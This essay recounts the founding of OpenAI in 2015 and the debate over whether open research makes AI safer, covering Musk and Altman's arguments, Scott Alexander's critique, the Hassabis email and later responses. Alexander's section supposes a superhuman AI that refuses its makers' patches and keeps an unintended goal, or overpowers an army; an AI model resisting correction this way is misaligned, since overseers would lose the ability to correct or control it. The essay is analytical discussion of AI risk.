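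By 2026 Sikka was giving a more commercial account. "We had to have an AI platform that we could use," he told an audience in India, according to Business Today. The two accounts are compatible, but the business case for a donation was never very strong, because Infosys got no shares and its competitors would be free to use anything OpenAI published.

Companies that rent out computing power had a more direct interest. In September 2016 Microsoft, which was not among the original backers, offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million. Under the draft terms in *OpenAI Email Archives*, OpenAI would in return promote Microsoft's cloud and try out its AI software. Microsoft hoped to attract a new generation of developers. Musk wrote that the offer made him "feel nauseous". Microsoft then agreed to drop the promotional terms and accept a $50 million deal that either side could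 end at any time. Amazon Web Services, which sold the same kind of service and had backed OpenAI from the start, may have had a similar motive, but that is a guess based on Microsoft's behaviour.

IBM, which had been working on AI for decades, heard about OpenAI on the Friday of the launch, like nearly everyone else. Rob High, a senior engineer there, told Higginbotham that IBM wanted to learn more and get involved. Altman said he had spoken "very casually" to someone connected with Watson, IBM's AI system, but IBM could find no record of the conversation.

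## The dispute over open research as a safety measure

OpenAI's launch post barely explained how a laboratory that meant to build advanced AI would make anyone safer. In a joint interview published the same day, Musk and Altman told Steven Levy of Backchannel, an online technology magazine, that AI would be safest if everybody had it. Critics attacked this argument within days, and by early January one of OpenAI's founders had privately conceded part of their criticism.

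### The headlines

Headline writers presented OpenAI as a defence against dangerous machines. Levy's interview was titled "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over". The Verge's launch-day report, which survives in a copy, Techyes' *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit*, had a headline about stopping AI "from ruining the world". MIT Technology Review's headline used the gentler phrase "kinder AI", which the article explained as AI that "won't leave humans behind".

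The founders' own wording was milder than any of these. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* quoted their main sentence on risk, which gave equal weight to benefit and damage. The Verge's reporter described the launch post as "somewhat more measured" than the interview and wrote that it was unclear how much OpenAI would work on the dangers of AI.

Many programmers saw both versions. *HN Time Capsule* (2015), a record of that day's front page on the discussion site Hacker News, lists the launch post first, with 376 comments, and the Backchannel interview second, with 171. Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, Altman's firm, so its readers were not a typical audience.

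The alarming headlines had some basis in the interview. Musk told Levy that he would be "super-conscious personally of safety", and that if OpenAI saw a potential safety risk, "we will want to make that public". That promise could mean publishing a warning about a dangerous system or publishing the system itself, which was what worried the critics.

### The case Musk and Altman made

In the passages that Slate Star Codex quoted from the interview, the argument goes roughly like this:

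1. Somebody will build AI that surpasses human intelligence. Altman expected OpenAI's own work to do so.
2. The greatest danger is a single AI, or a single owner of one, far more powerful than everyone else.
3. If many people have AIs, the well-meaning majority can restrain the few who would do harm.
4. OpenAI should therefore share what it makes.

Altman named no exceptions when he said, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." People who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their changes.

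Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used its technology. Musk called this "an excellent question" and said they had debated it quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and can contain the bad ones together, and he thought "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. With only one enormously powerful AI, he said, nothing could counteract it if it failed or a bad actor obtained it.

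Elektor, an electronics magazine, quoted Musk comparing AI to email and phone apps, which people think of as extensions of themselves. He wanted AI to develop like that instead of as "a large central intelligence". Elektor's writer concluded that such AI would be as good and as bad for humanity as people already are for each other.

The argument works only if the AIs are roughly equal in power, their owners can control them, and defending against an AI is about as easy as attacking with one. Neither man stated these conditions in these passages, and most of the replies were about whether they would hold.

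### Was there anything to fear?

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing advanced AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI's critics in AI safety mostly agreed with him. The doubters were outside that group, and they questioned whether advanced AI would be dangerous more than whether it would arrive.

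Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, told readers of Fortune's newsletter that he was not frightened, because his study of history suggested to him that humans eventually harness technology and not the other way round. He recalled a disagreement at the TED conference that March between Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who worries about superintelligent machines, and Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute for Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Etzioni thought AI would help people solve real problems, not exterminate them. Lashinsky still kept AI on his "very long list" of concerns. His argument from history is weak because earlier technologies could not make plans of their own, as the machines that worry Bostrom could.

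MIT Technology Review's reporter thought the mostly mathematical programme at NIPS was hardly a reason to fear for humanity, despite the conference's symposium on ethics. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, was milder still in his blog post *Learning to avoid not making an AI*. He listed OpenAI among the week's notable events and asked what it would do better than the National Science Foundation, the American government agency that funds basic research. He added that he could think of many possibilities.

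### Is a single owner the worst outcome?

Musk and Altman had particular owners in mind. Altman named Google in the interview. In February 2016, Musk wrote to Brockman that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Scott Alexander published the best-known reply on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December. He thought Musk and Altman were wrong to focus on who would use a superhuman AI, because the hard part would be getting it to do what anybody wanted. He wrote that the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if Dr. Evil had a superintelligence under his control.

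His example was Google Maps, which has a fairly simple task and has had years of work from excellent engineers, but still occasionally directs people to drive off a cliff. Google then patches the program. A machine more powerful than its makers might not accept a patch. It might even understand that they hadn't intended its goal, and keep the goal anyway.

Alexander also doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible. Microsoft once seemed certain to dominate the internet, before Apple and Google overtook it. A government could break up or regulate a company that became too powerful, unless the company's AI grew strong enough to defeat an army before anyone noticed. But if AI could improve that fast, OpenAI would be unwise to give its research to everyone.

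This last argument is clever, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a government wants the AI for itself, or that a company gains influence too gradually to provoke a response. Alexander did consider a company that secretly built an AI more powerful than the American government, and found it only "sort of scary" next to human extinction. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely could reasonably worry more about Google.

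He was also slightly unfair to Altman, who had mentioned an AI that "goes off the rails" as well as one in the hands of Dr. Evil. Altman was relying on other AIs to deal with both.

Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI?* (2015) quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly in California, on a different problem with the founders' aims. They wanted a good outcome for all, he said, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" Lin noted that some of the backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share. He also did not think that removing the profit motive would stop things from going wrong. Musk's idea of AI as an extension of each person is a partial answer to Lin's question, because everyone would then choose their own goals, but that idea is itself quite libertarian.

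### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander replaced the Dr. Evil scenario with a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his own until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Good can only win if he starts well ahead. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have that lead, because the smartest researchers would see what was at stake and join him.

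Alexander writes that openness means "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed". Suppose Dr. Good is ahead of Dr. Amoral but needs time for testing. He finishes first only if his lead is longer than the testing takes. If he publishes each discovery as he makes it, Dr. Amoral can download the latest design and start from there, so the lead shrinks to about zero and even a short period of testing lets Dr. Amoral finish first.

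The example is persuasive for a laboratory that leads the field. But OpenAI had no lead in December 2015, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already publishing much of their research. A laboratory that is behind gives away very little by publishing. So the objection was weak against OpenAI's first papers, but would be much stronger if OpenAI succeeded.

Alexander's argument also depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman too quickly for anyone to react. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense in a slow takeoff, where many people would have AIs of similar strength and could correct mistakes as they went.

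To argue that a hard takeoff was plausible, he made up a scale of intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each animal required. Cows scored 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but humans needed only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If most of the difference that matters lies in the last fraction of the scale, researchers who built an AI as intelligent as a cow might need little more than extra computing power to pass human level.

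Alexander chose the numbers on the scale himself, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. AI has improved enormously since 2015 through a long series of systems from competing companies. So far, this looks more like the slow case, but it doesn't show what will happen once AI does most of the research on its own successors.

Alexander seems to have been more certain when he first wrote his Slate Star Codex essay, and he probably softened it after the Future of Life Institute copied it. In the institute's copy, he writes "I think we live in a different world", one in which AI advances quickly and is very hard to control. In the version on his own site, he asks what would follow "if we don't live in a world where progress is slow".

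Alexander knew that several of the founders had read Bostrom and took the danger seriously. He guessed that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who saw careless competitors pulling ahead, and he hoped that its leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. In November, Altman had proposed one to Musk, the rule about board consent, but the launch post left it out, so Alexander had no way of knowing about it.

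### Could many AIs restrain a bad one?

Several people compared AI with nuclear weapons. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a blog post of 26 December, asks whether people should publish the technology for nuclear bombs on the theory that more good guys than bad guys would build them. The blogger admitted that AI was a different sort of technology, but had begun to worry about killer AI only after OpenAI was founded.

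On a web forum about the risks of advanced AI, one reader argued that good intentions might not be enough, because some attacks have no defence and others are much harder to stop than to carry out. A bomber can pick the least protected building, while the defenders have to protect all of them. The good majority Altman was counting on might therefore lose to a few bad people, even with equally powerful AIs. Other readers pointed out that if nobody had solved the control problem, creating many AIs would only mean that many were uncontrolled. Systems copied from one published design would probably also share its faults, which would make them poor checks on each other.

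The effect of publishing a design for human-level AI also depends on how much computing power it needs. Langford estimated an upper limit of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for the human brain by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>4</sup> connections each and 10<sup>2</sup> signals a second. He suspected that human-level AI would need far less, perhaps only what a single GPU could do. If so, anyone who downloaded a finished design, including Dr. Amoral, could run it on a good desktop computer. If it needs a huge computing centre, it would be out of reach for careless amateurs, but also for the ordinary people whom Musk and Altman were counting on to keep bad actors in check. Publishing the design would then mainly help other large companies and governments.

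Some AI researchers also supported openness. Ben Goertzel, co-founder of the open-source AI project OpenCog, wrote in *OpenAI — quick thoughts* that Musk had "come to the right conclusion". He and a colleague had argued some years earlier that open source was the best practical path to safe AI. Goertzel also had something to gain, since he hoped that OpenAI might one day put money or staff into OpenCog.

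### Safety researchers and their readers

The friendliest public reaction from a safety organisation came on launch day from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, or how to make very capable AI pursue the goals people intend. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), MIRI's head, Nate Soares, called the launch the biggest news of an eventful month. He had been talking to Altman and Brockman while they assembled their team, and looked forward to working with them. He was optimistic that OpenAI would produce research on alignment as well as on making AI more capable.

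In November 2021 Soares struck out the sentence about his optimism and added a note. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, but had expressed only the optimism. He had also meant to describe OpenAI as mainly a capabilities laboratory that might do a good amount of alignment research too. He was recalling his views from six years earlier, and OpenAI had since become much more controversial, so the note may exaggerate his pessimism. But it is still a good reason not to treat his welcome as a full account of his views at the time. He had recently been in talks with the founders and hoped to collaborate, and few people in that position would have published their doubts.

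Readers on the AI-risk forum worried mostly that free deep-learning research would help everyone build AI faster, without any matching help for the people trying to make it safe. One reader wrote that the range of possible outcomes over the next few decades had just become much wider. Another increased a quarterly donation to MIRI by 5 percent of their income.

Some were more hopeful. One suggested that another billion dollars would not speed up AI research much if the field was short of talented people rather than money, and that closer contact between OpenAI and MIRI might do some good.

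### Hassabis's email

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning him that his new project was dangerous. The sender had seen him and others at OpenAI "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews. He wrote that open sourcing was no panacea for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

The sender's name is blacked out in the email archive. Digitpatrox, a website that describes the court documents, identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Its quotation differs from the archive's by one word, but the message is clearly the same. Hassabis had a stake in the dispute, since DeepMind was a leader in the field and had just tried to keep researchers from joining OpenAI. But Alexander, who had no laboratory, had already made the same argument.

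Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute any of this, and wrote, "As we get closer to building AI, it will make sense to start being ..." He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

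Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Sutskever's answer kept the aim of sharing the benefits but dropped the promise to always share the technology. It was a sensible reply to Dr. Good's problem, because a laboratory could share while it was behind and stop as it took the lead. But it undid much of the answer to Dr. Evil, which had depended on everyone having the AI. If OpenAI eventually kept the science to itself, it could become the single powerful owner that Altman had warned about, and people would have to trust it to behave well.

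The exchange did not necessarily mark a change of mind. In June 2015 Altman had already written to Musk about "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". OpenAI's public position on openness in December was more absolute than the private plans before and after it.

OpenAI published Sutskever's answer and Musk's "Yup" in March 2024 to show that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI). The quotation in the main text of its post ended just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was good for recruitment.

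### The argument after January 2016

The founders' answers to reporters soon became more careful. In March 2016 a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a proposed reply for approval. He wrote that doing so seemed best in the short term, but that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He still thought many AIs could keep a bad actor in check, but now specified that they would need "about the same capabilities". He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

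*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) assessed several forms of openness separately. According to the summary quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, perhaps so close that no developer could win while taking precautions. In Dr. Good's race, the first kind of openness helps everyone test their systems, and the second shrinks the leader's head start. OpenAI's launch post had offered papers, code and patents without distinguishing between the two kinds.

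Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander that March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing for openness. He wanted overwhelming public opinion in favour of transparent AI and against large secret projects. This political case for openness doesn't require Altman's assumption that AIs will police each other. In August, Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community itself disagreed about openness. She thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI.

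Some powerful people still thought the fear of AI was silly. In April 2016 a New York Times assistant asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's warnings "hysterical". Musk replied that any powerful technology was a double-edged sword and that nobody should assume AI had only one edge. He wrote that he had created OpenAI to make sure no single company or person controlled AI.

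A harsher criticism came after Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI its biggest grant to date. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay by a critic who worried about superintelligence, objects to the laboratory's existence as well as its openness. It argues that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work, but would have to hurry with a credible rival behind it. If neither laboratory was on the way to superintelligence, the essay adds, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups that studied the problem directly. The author had found nobody in the AI-risk community who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. The argument about DeepMind depends on trusting it to slow down, and Musk did not trust it to do so.

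According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors in May 2026 that Altman and Brockman had violated OpenAI's founding charter by failing to open-source their technology or prioritise safety. If Alexander and Hassabis were right, a laboratory near the front of the field could not fully do both. The jury did not have to consider this conflict because it ruled only on timing.
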